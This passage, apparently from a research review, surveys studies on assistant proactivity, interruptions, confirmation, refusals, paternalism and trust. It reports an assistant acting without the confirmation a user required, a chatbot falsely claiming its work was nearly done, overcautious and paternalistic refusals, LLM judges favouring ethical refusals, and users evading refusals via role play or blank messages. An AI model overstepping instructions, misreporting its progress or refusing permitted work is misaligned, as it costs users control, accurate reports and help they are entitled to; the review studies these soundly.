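An ordinary chatbot rarely starts a conversation, but it can still intrude by adding unrequested material to its answers. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 34 finance professionals who used GPT-4o for a complex valuation, and estimated from the transcripts how much needless mental effort each conversation demanded. People who used more of the AI's content tended to produce better work, but more needless effort was associated with worse work, especially among the less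 experienced. The strongest predictor of a decline in quality was the model switching to a different part of the task unprompted. The study was observational, so the model may have changed direction because the work was already going badly. The finding is still a reason to be careful with the extra suggestions that assistants attach to their answers.

### Choosing when to speak in a driverless car

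In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) studied timing more directly. They had 41 people wear a virtual-reality headset and ride in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car. Passengers watched the road, used a phone with regular breaks, or watched a video on the phone without a break. On one set of rides, a recorded voice announced every event immediately. On the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. The researchers had fixed these choices beforehand, so the system did not learn from passengers or detect their mood.

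After each set of rides, passengers rated how disruptive the car's communication was and how much they trusted it, on scales from 1 to 7. The selective policy cut disruption from 3.98 to 2.02. Trust rose from 4.66 to 5.08, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Passengers also rated each event separately. In the table, the number before each arrow is the average rating when the car always spoke immediately, and the number after it is the average under the selective policy.

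| Event | Passenger | Selective policy | Interruption | Usefulness | Trust in the decision to speak or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 | 5.29 → 4.63 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 | 5.05 → 4.71 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone with breaks | Immediate | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 | 5.88 → 5.56 |
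| Later arrival time | Phone with breaks | Delayed | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 | 4.44 → 4.88 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Video | Delayed | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 | 4.73 → 5.00 |
| Slight slowdown | Video | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 | 4.29 → 4.98 |

Some of the fall in disruption was almost inevitable, because a silent car can't interrupt. The delayed messages are a better test because they gave passengers the same information. They were about as useful but felt much less intrusive. The arrival-time message came during a break in the phone task, as the research on interruptions recommends. But the message about the drop-off point came while the video was still playing, and it benefited at least as much from the delay. The experiment therefore supports delaying messages, but it doesn't show that the benefit came from waiting for a natural break.

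#### Why less disruption did not clearly raise trust

Timing may still affect trust. The 95% confidence interval for the change in trust runs from −0.20 to +1.05, so the true effect could be zero or a gain of a full point. With 41 people, the researchers could easily detect a two-point fall in disruption but could miss a modest rise in trust.

Average trust barely differed between the policies (4.95 and 4.96), but ratings of individual events suggest that the effect of silence depended on the event's importance. Trust tended to fall when the car did not mention a pedestrian and to rise when it did not mention a slight slowdown. None of the changes for single events was statistically significant, but the difference between important and unimportant events was.

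Passengers' comments suggest a reason. One didn't need narration of what was "already obvious from the windshield", but another said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". A passenger who sees a pedestrian may still want to know that the car has detected them. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, good timing may show consideration, but it doesn't show the ability to drive safely, and silence can hide evidence of that ability. People who already trusted driverless cars responded better to the selective policy, perhaps because they needed less of this evidence.

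Designers should therefore not assume that making an assistant less annoying makes people trust it more. Hamid and colleagues suggest briefly acknowledging an important event immediately and leaving the details for later. That might preserve the reassurance while interrupting less, but they did not test it. Their passengers were also aged 19 to 30 and at no risk of a crash, so results could differ on a real ride.

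### Asking for confirmation before acting

Acting without being asked has consequences that a badly timed interruption doesn't. Many assistants can now call tools, which means they can operate other software to send a message, make a booking or file a form. A simple safeguard is for the assistant to show the user what it is about to do and wait for approval.

Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, tested this safeguard with employed adults in Germany. Participants played an employee who had to request a business trip through a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot filed the request as soon as it had the necessary details, while for the other, it first showed the details and asked for confirmation. The paper's summary reports 451 participants, but the analysis covers 462.

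Asking for confirmation had no significant effect on trust or autonomy, or on how transparent, easy to use or useful people found the chatbot. The groups differed significantly only when the researchers analysed all five ratings together, and then only just (p = 0.047). The researchers conclude that confirmation shapes the overall experience, which is a generous reading because the combined result does not show which version people preferred or why. Their full statistical model, which also included age and gender, explained only 3.5% of the variation in the ratings.

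The task makes the result less surprising. Participants had been told to file a travel request, so a chatbot that filed one was doing what they wanted. The trip was imaginary, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. By Horvitz's rule, asking for confirmation has little benefit when the assistant is nearly certain what the user wants and a wrong action does little harm. The experiment could not show how trust changes after an assistant does something the user would never have approved.

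The results suggest that designers shouldn't expect a confirmation button to make people trust an assistant with routine tasks, but they don't justify removing confirmation from payments or deletions. Confirmation is mainly useful for stopping mistakes, which an evaluator could measure by planting errors in the details users are asked to confirm and counting how many users catch them.

### Cutting in while someone is speaking

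A user can leave a written message for later, but a voice assistant that interrupts may stop her mid-sentence. Newer voice models can interrupt at any moment because they are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. Studies of how this affects trust are hard to find. Most of the research measures whether the systems take turns correctly rather than how people feel about the mistakes.

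Pauses are the main difficulty in judging when to speak. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026) describes a question that trails off into 1.5 seconds of silence. One speaker may expect an immediate answer, while another may still be thinking. *TurnBench* (2026) tested 14 systems, and the strongest detected 84.5% of the points at which a speaker had finished. An assistant that misses one of these points responds late, while one that mistakes a pause for the end of a turn interrupts, which the benchmark scores as a false alarm. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) describes a similar measure, the takeover rate, which is how often a system starts speaking when it shouldn't. None of these measures shows how much users mind a late reply or an interruption.

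An assistant may also interrupt on purpose, for example to warn of danger. According to *Instruct-FD* (2026), an earlier benchmark that covers interruptions by models deals mainly with safety, where people are probably most willing to accept them. Norms differ in other situations, and *DuplexGen* (2026) argues that models trained only on conversations between people may learn general timing but not what users expect in a particular setting. The fasting woman might welcome an interruption if she misreads the dose on a medicine bottle, but not while she is describing a bad day.

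The evidence on how users react is indirect. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people judged storyboards of voice assistants offering unrequested help. Some were uncomfortable with the assistant's constant presence and worried about privacy and intrusion, but they were responding to drawings and had not been interrupted themselves. *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) covers the reverse case, in which people interrupted a robot 121 times in about three and a half hours. The researchers classed 76% of these interruptions as disruptive rather than cooperative. People evidently feel free to interrupt a machine, but this doesn't mean they would accept being interrupted by one.

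### What a designer can choose

**Timing.** If information will still be useful later, the assistant can usually wait to deliver it. It should try to speak when the user has finished something, such as running a program, rather than when she has merely gone quiet. The user should still be able to get a delayed message. One of Hamid and colleagues' passengers was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely". The assistant should also check that the information is still correct before delivering it, since a warning about a late arrival is useless if the car has made up the time.

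**Intervention depth** is how far the assistant goes without being asked. The lunch invitation shows that a wrong guess has worse consequences the further the assistant goes.

| Depth | What the assistant does | If the woman did not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Leaves the email alone | Nothing happens |
| Suggest | Offers to add the lunch to her calendar | She ignores a short note |
| Prepare | Drafts a calendar entry and an acceptance for her to check | She reads and discards them |
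| Act | Adds the entry and accepts the invitation | She has to notice the mistake and explain it to her friend |

An assistant therefore needs less evidence to make a suggestion than to act. It can also act more fully on some parts of a task than on others, for instance by adding the calendar entry, which she can easily delete, but only drafting the reply.

**Confirmation.** The assistant should ask before actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, such as sending, paying or deleting. Asking about everything slows the user down. In a study by Pu and colleagues, students sometimes had to approve changes as small as a variable name. A good confirmation states exactly what will happen ("Accept lunch with Anna on Thursday at 1 pm?") so the user can catch mistakes.

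An assistant that interrupts should have an off switch, because people's wishes change during the day. One student already turned the coding assistant GitHub Copilot off to concentrate and on again for ideas. An assistant can also adjust when its offers are ignored. Pu and colleagues' prototype waited 30 seconds longer before its next offer each time a student ignored one made during a pause. Users don't have to change a setting for this to happen, but they still need the off switch because they may want the interruptions to stop immediately.

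A single on/off switch may be too limited, since one of the car passengers wanted urgent news even when busy. Separate controls for suggestions, actions and urgent warnings would let people turn off one without losing the others. Many people never change their settings, so the defaults matter too. Turning everything off by default, as Microsoft did with Clippy, protects them from intrusion but may keep them from ever discovering useful help. A sensible compromise is to start with occasional suggestions and allow unrequested actions only after the user has turned them on. The control should appear in the message itself, like the slider in Horvitz's prototype, so that people don't have to search for it after an interruption.

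## What repeated friction does to trust and use

An off switch can stop unwanted interruptions, but regular users will still repeatedly meet refusals, referrals and corrections. In 698 of the 2,550 conversations (27%) in Nepal and colleagues' audit, the chatbot was still recommending outside help after ten refusals. Users may get used to this friction and plan around it, or each new instance may lower their opinion of the assistant until they give up on it. Most of the experiments described so far can't show which, because they measured reactions to one reply or one short session.

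### Frequent refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues varied how often an assistant refused. They showed each of 599 people in the United States 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and geography, along with an AI's replies. The assistant answered every question for some participants and refused two or four for others. Some refusals said only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others explained that the assistant had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. Half of the answers it gave were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

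| Satisfaction with refusals | Two refusals in 18 | Four refusals in 18 |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Reason given | 1.91 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent, the gain was small enough that it could have been chance. People may have tired of the repeated wording rather than of the refusals, because the assistant had only two reasons to give. Those who met two refusals saw each reason once, while those who met four saw each one twice.

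Participants disliked refusals even when they were rare and explained. False answers scored about a point and a half higher than refusals, although participants rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

In this experiment, each refusal lowered satisfaction at that moment but had no visible effect on anything else. Satisfaction with the assistant's actual answers was much the same in every group. Across all 18 replies, satisfaction averaged 3.38 when the assistant never refused and 3.21 when it gave two explained refusals. Replacing two average replies with two that score 1.91 would by itself lower the average to 3.22, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. The order of replies was random, so Nahar and colleagues could not check whether people judged an answer more harshly just after a refusal.

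At the end, participants gave overall ratings of the assistant on 13 items, including its warmth, competence and trustworthiness and whether they intended to use it again. Ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, except among people with a high need for cognitive closure, who want definite answers and dislike ambiguity. They rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so an assistant that always answers can mislead them more easily than other users.

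Participants did not find the assistant's answers more believable when it admitted ignorance on other questions. They were right not to, because the refusals had replaced true and false answers in equal numbers, and half of the remaining answers were still false. People might find an assistant more believable if it refused mainly when it would have been wrong.

In each of these refusals, the assistant said it didn't know the answer and expressed no concern for the user. They therefore resemble the technical refusals that Pasch's voters punished less than ethical ones. The experiment can't show what would happen if an assistant told the fasting woman four times in one afternoon that it was worried about her.

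The refusals, at two in 18 (11%), were also more frequent than most people encounter. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports refusals in about 2.5% of replies in one large collection of chat logs and under 1% in another. Kireyev, who used different labels, found rates of 2 to 6% in ordinary traffic from the second collection. Someone who often asks about a borderline subject could still see a rate of 11%.

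### Ignoring an instruction

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) found a much sharper reaction to a different kind of friction. Thirty students and professionals, all familiar with language models, read logs of an assistant's work over a simulated week and judged it as if they were the user. In one log, a user taking a language class tells the assistant, "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." On Day 2 it asks first. On Day 4 it books a session without asking and tells her afterwards. The slot was free and the booking was correct, so the only fault was that it ignored her instruction. In other logs, the assistant kept asking for approval after the user had told it to go ahead alone.

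When two assistants did equally good work, participants chose the one that kept to the user's preferred intervention depth in 88.3% of comparisons. The figure was similar whether or not participants shared that preference (85.7% and 90.6%). They seem to have judged whether the assistant respected the user rather than whether it suited their own taste.

The researchers then made people choose between respect and quality. One assistant kept to the user's preferred depth but left something out, such as the translation of a phrase. The other did complete work at the wrong depth. The respectful assistant got 68.3% of choices when the user had asked to approve everything, but only 15.0% when she had delegated the task. To get better work, people will put up with needless questions, but they are much less willing to accept action without permission. Skipping confirmation had no significant effect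 on trust in Hennekeuser and colleagues' travel experiment, but no participant had asked to confirm anything.

Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 5 after Days 2, 4 and 7. "Good" in the table means the assistant worked at the depth the user wanted.

| Conduct | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Good, then bad | −1.86 |
| Bad, then good | +1.27 |
| Good, then good again | +0.17 |
| Bad, then bad again | −0.44 |

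When good conduct came before and after a single lapse, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness. One participant explained that "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

#### If good and bad conduct alternate

A lapse costs 1.86 points and a return to good conduct recovers 1.27, so each cycle loses 0.59. Starting from 4.43, the averages give this projection:

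| | Start | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle | Fourth cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the lapse | – | 2.57 | 1.98 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| After good conduct resumes | 4.43 | 3.84 | 3.25 | 2.66 | – |

On this projection, an assistant that behaves well half the time loses a little more trust with every cycle rather than settling at a moderate level. It would need four or five good actions after each lapse to regain the lost trust, because every good action after the first adds only 0.17.

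The projection is rough. In the first cycle it predicts 3.84, but participants gave 3.43. By the fourth lapse it falls below 1, the lowest possible rating, so the steps must shrink as trust falls. The scale may also cause some of the asymmetry, since trust near the top has further to fall than trust near the middle has to rise. The gain of 0.17 may also be too low, because people who already trusted the assistant had little room to go higher.

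The averages also combine different sequences and different people. The ratings for the single-lapse sequence (4.43, 3.43 and 4.71) are all consistent with averages over seven people, so as few as seven may have seen it. Nobody rated more than three actions in a log. Participants read the simulated week in one sitting, and the questionnaire reminded them of their earlier rating, which may have prompted them to record a change. The finding that losses exceed gains is believable, but the exact ratio is too uncertain to design around.

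One ignored instruction lowered ratings by almost two points out of five, whereas four refusals in 18 did not lower people's overall opinion of the assistant. Mayer and colleagues' account of trust may explain the difference. When an assistant declines a question for lack of knowledge, the user has reason to doubt its ability on that question and can look elsewhere. If it does what she told it not to do, she has reason to doubt its integrity, and that doubt applies to everything she might delegate. The methods also differed, since Nahar and colleagues' participants each judged one assistant once, whereas Oh and colleagues' participants watched an assistant's conduct change. If the fasting woman tells an assistant to stop commenting on her weight and it comments on it again the next day, her case is closer to the ignored instruction.

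### Repairing the damage

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested whether it matters who corrects an assistant's mistake. They recruited 120 people, though their statistics imply they analysed about 102. A friendly chatbot called Drew made small talk with each person and then told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, the correction came from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page. Participants then rated Drew from 1 to 7.

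| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

The corrections worked about equally well whoever made them, but people thought better of Drew when it corrected itself. Several took this as a sign of honesty. When someone else made the correction, a few came to distrust Drew's earlier warmth. One felt that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

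Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserves credibility, but they did not measure trust before the mistake, so they can't tell how much trust any group lost or recovered. In the self-correction group, Drew also ended by explaining the facts correctly, while in the other groups somebody else did. This may explain some of the self-correction group's advantage in expertise.

The experiment involved one factual error in one session, so applying it to paternalism takes some guesswork. The equivalent for the fasting woman might be, "You asked for menus and I talked about your weight instead. Here are the menus." This admits the mistake and gives her what she wanted, and she would probably prefer it to silence. But while correcting a factual error settles the matter, she also needs to know whether the assistant will redirect her again. In research on robots that Sen and Lee cite, apologies,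 explanations and promises did not fully restore trust after repeated violations, but a robot that showed it had improved could end up more trusted than at the start.

Apologies also seem to matter outside the laboratory. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates between December 2022 and January 2024. Of the conversation features examined, apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of how much a student used it the next week, nearly twice as strong as the most predictive student task. The researchers suggest that students get a distinct satisfaction from seeing a breakdown acknowledged and fixed.

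An apology may also just indicate a committed user, since ChatGPT usually apologises after someone has bothered to object. Apologies did little good without a fix. One student debugging code got an apology at every turn but no working solution, and wrote back "all these dont work".

### What users do after a refusal

Ammari and colleagues also recorded how students reacted when ChatGPT said it could not do something. One student asked it to answer a job interview question in its own voice, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a useful outline. Another student wanted it to compare two pages of a colouring book, which it could not see. That student replied "dumbass" and ended the conversation.

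Replies in which ChatGPT stated its limitations predicted less use the following week, about as strongly as wrong or inconsistent answers did. Yet they also predicted a longer time before a student stopped using ChatGPT altogether. Ammari and colleagues explain this by pointing to students who adapted their requests and stayed. A simpler explanation is that people who use ChatGPT for longer encounter more of everything, including stated limitations. Taken literally, the figure means that stated limitations cut the risk of quitting by 97%, and the same analysis gives almost identical figures for errors, writing code and job applications. The result for the following week is more informative, though it also comes from only 36 students and can't establish the cause.

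Kireyev found in the logs that refusals ended some conversations early and had no clear effect on others, and also used a language model to sort 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Of the messages that contained text, 58% retried or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to get round the refusal with tricks such as role play, so most people who continued still wanted what the model had refused. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages were blank. A blank message makes the model try again, and a spot check found that it often then supplied what it had just refused, so users who discover this learn that ignoring a refusal can work.

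All of these conversations began with a request that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, and many of the users were probably testing the models. A person with an ordinary question may give up sooner or rephrase it.

Kireyev also found that the wording of a refusal may affect whether people leave. For one version of GPT-4, short refusals lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6, although the model may also have given short refusals to different kinds of request. Simple comparisons can badly overstate the damage refusals do. Users of a model called Koala were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but once Kireyev allowed for the content of the request, the gap shrank to about 3 points, which could be chance. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply, so a company that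 skipped this adjustment would overestimate how many departures its safety rules cause.

Refusals do not seem to cause most complaints either. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, refusals were no more common among replies that drew negative feedback than among other replies. This may be because refusals are rare, or because people who are refused rephrase their request or leave without complaining.

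### Staying without trusting

Interviews provide the strongest evidence that friction need not drive people away. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users. They collected video diaries, interviewed people at home or at work for about two hours, and later spoke to 12 of them again. Most participants felt that chatbots had increased their agency, by which the researchers mean the ability to act meaningfully on the world around them. This feeling influenced whether people kept using chatbots more than the chatbots' mistakes did.

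Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It assured her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it. She said the same technology had helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and one ruined evening did not outweigh that. Sal, a medical student, got investment advice based on an invented figure, but he laughed it off, saying he had never trusted the technology in the first place.

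Beacock and colleagues argue that traditional models of trust no longer explain how people use AI, but their cases are less of a break with the past than that suggests. Lee and See separated trust from reliance in 2004, and Sal is a clear example of someone who relies on a system he doesn't trust. The interviews add a reason for this gap between trust and reliance, which is that people judge a chatbot by what it does for them as well as by how often it is right.

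The study recruited people who still used chatbots every day, so it missed anyone who had given up after a bad experience and could hardly have found that errors drive people away. Jigsaw, part of Google, funded the research. Google sells a chatbot, but the researchers still reported participants' fears of becoming dependent and losing skills.

The larger difficulty is that Rhonda's and Sal's chatbots made mistakes, but neither refused them anything for their own good or told them what they really felt. A paternalistic reply takes away a choice, which a mistake does not, and these people valued their sense of choice and capability. Users who forgive errors because an assistant makes them more capable might be less forgiving when it restricts their choices, but nobody has tested this.

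Some people also blame themselves when an exchange goes badly. Lila, another participant, often got stuck revising the same work email with ChatGPT and then berated herself for wasting time. She believed whatever it wrote was better than anything she could write. This kind of friction may lower a user's self-confidence without changing their trust in the assistant.

### Who actually leaves

People often say that they will stop using an assistant. In Zheng and colleagues' study, for example, participants said they were much less willing to use a chatbot again after a flat refusal. Users also posted about cancelling their subscriptions after GPT-5.2, as they did in the #keep4o protest, but these posts are self-reports too, and nobody has matched them to account records.

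Observed behaviour is hard to interpret. Someone who ended a conversation in Kireyev's logs may have started another the next day. Kireyev also cites work by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues (2020) on a banking chatbot, where about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. These figures cover only customers who left. Without knowing how many others met the same failures and stayed, we can't conclude that customers have little patience. Bank customers can usually also phone or visit a branch, so they lose little by giving up on the chatbot.

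Examples of users switching to another chatbot for a single task are easier to find. Teddy, a salesman in Beacock and colleagues' study, normally used ChatGPT, but when it got stuck on a problem, he tried DeepSeek, which solved it at once. One of Tang and colleagues' participants "opted for Gemini" after ChatGPT had refused several times. Reactance theory would predict such switching, but users who switch don't necessarily close their accounts.

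People can also keep using a chatbot but limit it to simpler tasks. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot that paired chatbot conversations with users' own notes on the outcome, one participant became frustrated and "just resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well". Another sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, which would look like a success from the log and rating alone, but noted that about a tenth of what the chatbot wrote was inaccurate.

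The fasting woman might react in the same way. After a few lectures, she could stop asking about food and health but keep using the assistant for her spreadsheets every morning. Her account would stay active, and her ratings might improve because she would bring it only the requests it handles without lecturing her. The company would have to look at which subjects she no longer raises to notice the loss.

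## Testing an assistant for perceived paternalism

To find out that the fasting woman felt patronised, an evaluator has to ask her what she thinks of the assistant and how its replies made her feel, and record what she does next.

### Choosing the measures

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust separates trust in competence from trust in character. In Ullman and Malle's 2019 version (*MDMT*), people rate an agent on 16 terms from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very). The average of eight terms, such as "reliable" and "skilled", measures capacity trust, and the average of the other eight, such as "principled" and "sincere", measures moral trust. People can also mark a term "Does Not Fit", and the evaluator leaves those answers out of the average. The number of these answers is worth reporting, because the remaining ratings may come mostly from people who think software can have a character.

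None of the 16 terms covers goodwill, which matters here because a patronising assistant can seem honest and principled without seeming to be on the user's side. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes both a second version that adds benevolence and a ten-item short form for tracking trust over time. The paper does not list the final 20 items, as HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) points out, so an evaluator has to get them from the scale's developers.

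People's ratings tend to fall into just two clusters, performance and morality, so the scale can usually distinguish "incompetent" from "bad character", but less reliably "unkind" from "dishonest". It was also designed for robots, and *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) questions whether its validation carries over to real interactions. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues offer an alternative made for chatbots in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*.

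Researchers usually measure reactance with a set of items by the communication researchers Dillard and Shen. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* (Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues, 2021) prints them in full. People rate four statements about threats to their freedom and four about anger. Dillard and Shen measured negative thoughts by having people write their thoughts down, but large studies often use ratings instead. Ratings take less work, but they don't show whether a user objected to the tone, the restriction or a misreading. Adding one open question, such as "What went through your mind when you read this?", would help identify the objection.

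Some of the items suit lectures better than refusals. "The message tried to pressure me" fits a lecture on dieting, but a bare refusal contains no attempt to persuade. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, an experiment on patronising language in nutrition advice, has a version that suits refusals better: "My freedom to choose is taken away".

None of these scales measures perceived paternalism itself, since a user can also feel pressured by an advertisement that has nothing to do with her own good. An evaluator has to add items asking whether the user felt the assistant was pressuring her for her own good. Nobody has validated the item suggested in the table.

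| Measure | Sample item or record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | "Skilled" | Low ratings that come from being contradicted, not from poor answers |
| Moral trust | "Sincere" | Whether the user blames the model or the company |
| Threat to freedom | "The message tried to make a decision for me" | Limits the user never noticed |
| Anger | "This message makes me feel irritated" | Users who have resigned themselves to it |
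| Negative thoughts | "The thoughts I had… were mostly unfavorable" | What the thoughts were about |
| Perceived paternalism | "The assistant decided what was good for me" | Hidden limits, again |
| Returning | Used the assistant again within seven days | People with no alternative, and subjects they now avoid |
| Rephrasing | Sent the same request in other words | People who gave up at once |
| Leaving | Ended the conversation after the reply | Whether they left satisfied or annoyed |

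For unrequested readings of emotion, the evaluator can add a count from the transcripts, such as Kim's Interpretive Override Score.

Anger scores tend to cluster at the bottom of the scale. In Hachaturyan and colleagues' trial of 4,013 people in the United Kingdom, anger averaged between 1.90 and 1.98 out of 5 after videos about eating less sugar, compared with 1.51 after a video about earthquakes. Most people in *Don't touch that dial* also reported little anger. A small group of furious users can have little effect on the average, so the evaluator should also report how many people score above the midpoint.

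### Designing the comparison

To vary manner and content together, the evaluator needs four versions of the reply to the fasting request:

| | Plain | Moralising |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | "Long fasts carry risks. Here are menus for both days." | "Long fasts carry risks, and you should ask yourself why you want this. Here are menus for both days." |
| Open partial answer | "Long fasts carry risks. Here are some foods that are easy to digest. I've left out portions." | "Long fasts carry risks, and you should ask yourself why you want this. Here are some foods that are easy to digest. I've left out portions." |

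All four mention the risk, so the moralising versions add a judgement but no information about fasting. A test could then run as follows.

1. Recruit people who already use an assistant. Before they see any replies, ask what they think an assistant should refuse and how they usually take advice. One standard item for the second question is "I consider advice from others to be an intrusion".
2. Assign each person at random to one version for two weeks. If people switched between versions, a lecture on Monday could affect how they rate a plain reply on Tuesday.
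3. Let people bring their own requests. Apply the assigned version only to subjects chosen in advance, such as diet or money, and exclude emergencies and anything a person needs to know to stay safe.
4. Record behaviour throughout, and use the short trust scale every few days. Leave the items about paternalism until the end, because they reveal what the test is about.
5. Ask people what the assistant advised and what it left out. Then tell them what it withheld, and measure their trust again.

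The opinions in the first step have to be collected before people read any replies, because replies can change them. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on refusals, the kind of reply people received explained about 22% of the variance in their ethical judgements, while the motive they had been given explained almost none. Reading a refusal may make someone more or less inclined to think that refusing was right.

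### How many people a test needs

The evaluator has to decide how small an effect is worth detecting. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, which they call 80% power. A handy rule then gives the sample:

people per group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ difference²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to the 80% power.

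For ratings, a standardized difference of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation. In those units the variance is 1, so each group needs 16 ÷ 0.2², or about 400 people. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, the test could detect a difference of 0.3 points.

Detecting a change in return rates takes many more people. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p × (1 − p), where p is the average rate. For a drop from 60% to 55%, p is 0.575 and the variance is 0.244, so detecting it takes 16 × 0.244 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. With only 400 per group, the test would miss it about 70% of the time. A small study that finds no effect on return rates is therefore weak evidence that users don't mind paternalism.

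Crossing manner with content allows a study to measure the effects of both in the same 800 people. With 200 in each of the four versions, 400 people get plain replies and 400 get moralising ones. Testing whether moralising does more damage when the assistant also withholds something requires far more people. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the effect of moralising with withholding and its effect without would take about 800 people per version, or 3,200 in all.

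These figures count only people who finish the test. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) describes a survey that needed 246 people, but the researchers planned to recruit 378 because they expected only 65% to pass the attention checks. If 30% of people abandon a two-week test, 3,120 finishers require about 4,460 recruits. When measuring whether people return, the evaluator shouldn't simply discard those who drop out, because some may have quit because the assistant annoyed them.

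### When satisfaction rises but judgement gets worse

Suppose a company makes its assistant less preachy, and a test gives these invented results. The evaluator planted mistakes in some replies to low-stakes questions and corrected them afterwards.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Untouched replies with a serious mistake | 5% | 8% |
| Sound replies followed | 70% | 80% |
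| Faulty replies followed | 30% | 50% |

Users like the new version better and follow a larger share of its advice, both good and bad. The new version also gives more bad advice. Out of 1,000 replies, users reject 184 good ones, down from 285, and follow 40 bad ones, up from 15.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the subject. For restaurant tips, 101 fewer needless rejections may well outweigh 25 more bad tips accepted. For drug doses they would not, so the company should set a limit on harmful acceptances before it sees the results. It should also read the transcripts to see what changed. If the new version simply agrees with users more, the company has replaced paternalism with sycophancy. If the new version dropped useful warnings along with the lectures, restoring the warnings in plain words may keep most of the gain in satisfaction.

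Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva (2022) argue in *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration* that designers should sometimes lower trust to prevent complacency. They imagine an assistant that notices a user's fourth fast-food order in a week, asks why he wants it and offers healthier restaurants. They admit that users could find this confrontational. A test of this assistant might find lower satisfaction, higher perceived paternalism and healthier meals, and users would be right that it was steering them for their own good. The test could measure how much the assistant annoyed users and improved their meals, but not whether they should have to put up with the annoyance. The objection to paternalism largely disappears if the user chose to turn the feature on, as the paper's emphasis on user control suggests he could.

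### Automated judges

Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, so developers often have a language model judge replies instead. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, tested this method on refusals by giving GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B the same Chatbot Arena comparisons that users had voted on. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons when users judged them, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama 3 70B did.

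Those figures exaggerate the gap, because users declared far more ties than the models did. The table leaves out ties and shows how often each kind of reply won the remaining comparisons.

| Reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The models judged ordinary answers and technical refusals much as users did, but were more than twice as likely as users to favour an ethical refusal. They also preferred ethical refusals to technical ones, the opposite of users' preference. Pasch suspects that safety training taught the models to value ethical refusals, but did not test this. The users may also have been less forgiving because they had typed the requests and wanted answers, in which case people judging someone else's requests might have responded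 more like the models.

Pasch does not assume that the users were right, since a refusal can protect someone even if it annoys the user. But a judge that is lenient towards refusals on moral grounds will underestimate how paternalistic users find them.

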